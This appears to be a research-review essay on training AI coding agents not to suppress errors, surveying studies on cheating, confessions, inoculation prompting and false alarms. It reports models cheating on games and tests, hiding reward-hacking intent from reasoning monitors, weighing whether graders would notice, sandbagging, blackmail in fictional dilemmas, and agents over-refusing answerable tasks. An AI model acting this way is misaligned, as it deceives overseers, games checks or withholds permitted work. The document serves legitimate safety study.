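There is some evidence that models choose an honest option less often when it loses them more points. Gerson and Aditya had models play a game against a strong opponent, with 10 points for a win and −1 for a loss. The models could cheat or take a legitimate hint, which lowered their score. As the deduction for a hint increased, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more. When the deduction was 11 points, which made winning with a hint no better than losing, they almost never took one. Smaller models didn't show this pattern. The result supports rewarding honest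 reports, but the game had an explicit score and only 20 runs at each deduction, so it doesn't show how large the reward should be.

### The risk of teaching concealment

Penalising an agent when it is caught suppressing errors may teach it to avoid getting caught rather than to stop. Researchers at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker found a similar effect in 2025. They penalised a model whenever a monitor detected signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. With enough training, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning while it continued to hack, so the monitor raised fewer alarms.

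Some agents already take detection into account. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on a test that conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 35%, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Developers who penalise such reasoning could lose the evidence without changing the agent's decision to cheat.

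It is safer to penalise what the program does. Reassuring comments can't mislead a grader that disconnects the database and checks what the checkout receives. An agent could still learn to recognise the injected error, so the developer should keep some kinds of errors out of training and check whether the agent also improves on those. The developer should also avoid penalising the agent's reasoning, so that it remains useful as evidence.

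### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from the answer. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

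This raises the reward for reporting without giving the model a reason to stop trying. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not deceive the second grader as well. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance, so hacking earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can easily show how it hacked the tests, and the grader can easily confirm it. An honest confession earns more reward than a lie as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time.

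An experiment with a grader that was bad at counting supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at detecting wrong answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

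Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehaviour.

Confessions don't prevent an agent from suppressing an error. The checkout still receives a price of 0, though the overseer may now learn about it. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was mostly because they were genuinely confused, so an agent that writes a bad handler out of habit may not realise it has anything to confess. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may be honest only about what it is asked, so an overseer could ask specifically whether any handler, default or command hides a failure.

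In a later training run, confessions improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on one about deliberately underperforming. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but often didn't say it did this to avoid a consequence of scoring well. The experiments were also small compared with the training of commercial models. If developers used confessions to penalise the main answers, models would again have a reason to lie in them.

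*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a way to keep honesty training from affecting the agent's ordinary work. The developer trains an honest reviewer in a small set of additional weights and turns them off while the main model works. Confession training changes the weights the model uses for its tasks, so it could in theory make the model worse at them.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

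Developers can't remove every flaw from their graders, so some training will reward error suppression by mistake. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) tried to limit what a model learns from such training. They explicitly asked for the bad behaviour in each training prompt, for example by requesting code that only passes the given tests, and removed that instruction before using the model.

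A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that training strengthens a model's general tendency to cheat if it cheats unasked, but puts less pressure on its default behaviour if the prompt requested the cheating, because the model's behaviour then already matches the training example. Consistent with this, the prompts that made the original model misbehave most tended to work best.

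In four experiments where models learned from flawed examples, the method reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the skills the examples were meant to teach. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning with two small Qwen models. The models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt while the prompt described it, and almost never after the researchers removed the description.

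For error suppression, the training prompt might ask for code that keeps running even if it hides failures. A user who later asks for "robust" code could then bring the behaviour back. Wichers and colleagues found that their method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. The developer also has to know in advance which bad behaviour to request.

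The approach may not work if the developer replaces the prompts with training on synthetic documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that such training did not protect a model from the wider misalignment that can follow from learning to hack rewards.

### Examples and reasons

A more direct remedy is to train a model on examples of good error handling, but the model may learn only the cases in the examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

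Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined to misbehave in situations very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1%. But training on situations so close to the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits.

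A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well on the test and better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

None of these tests involved error handling, and training may affect a habit of writing bad handlers differently from a choice to blackmail someone. A developer could still apply the same idea by adding other examples alongside corrected versions of `get_price`. These could explain why a false price can do more harm than an error message, or show the model advising a programmer who wants to hide a failure before a deadline. The developer should then test the model on different forms of suppression, such as those in shell commands and final reports. If it improves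 only on price lookups, it has probably learned a narrow rule.

### Agents that stop or complain too readily

Each of these remedies could produce an agent that gives up on tasks it could have finished. To detect this, an overseer should test the agent on tasks with and without a fault. Dip and colleagues did so with three versions of GPT-5.6. These are the averages:

| Arrangement | Wrong answers when the API failed silently | Correct answers when nothing was wrong |
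|---|---|---|
| No check | 70.2% | 92.1% |
| The agent runs the check itself | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| The harness warns the agent | About 43% | 71.8% |
| The harness warns, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | About 28% | 78.7% |
| The harness withholds the suspect count | 0.5% | 98.1% |

Agents that ran the check themselves appear to have mostly refused to answer, even when the API was working (last column). The excellent result in the middle column may therefore overstate how well this remedy works.

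Coverage is the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With faults in a quarter of the tasks and no guard, the seven open models had a coverage of 90% and a risk of 24.6%. When the harness withheld suspect counts, coverage fell to 67% and risk to 3.3%. Per 100 tasks, this guard reduced wrong answers from about 22 to 2 and right answers from about 68 to 65.

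An overseer could give a coding agent two versions of each task, one possible and one made impossible by a contradictory test or an inaccessible service. The overseer could then measure how often the agent hides the problem in the impossible version and how often it stops in the possible one. When Zhong and colleagues let agents ask for help, performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

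When impossible tasks are rare in real work, an agent's false alarms can outnumber its justified reports. Suppose an agent gets 200 tasks a week, of which 10 are impossible. If it reports 90% of the impossible ones and wrongly reports failure on 10% of the others, the overseer receives 9 justified reports and 19 false alarms. An overseer who sees that mixture every week may start to ignore all the reports, including the justified ones. Developers can discourage false alarms in training by rewarding a report of failure only when the grader confirms that something prevented the agent from finishing.
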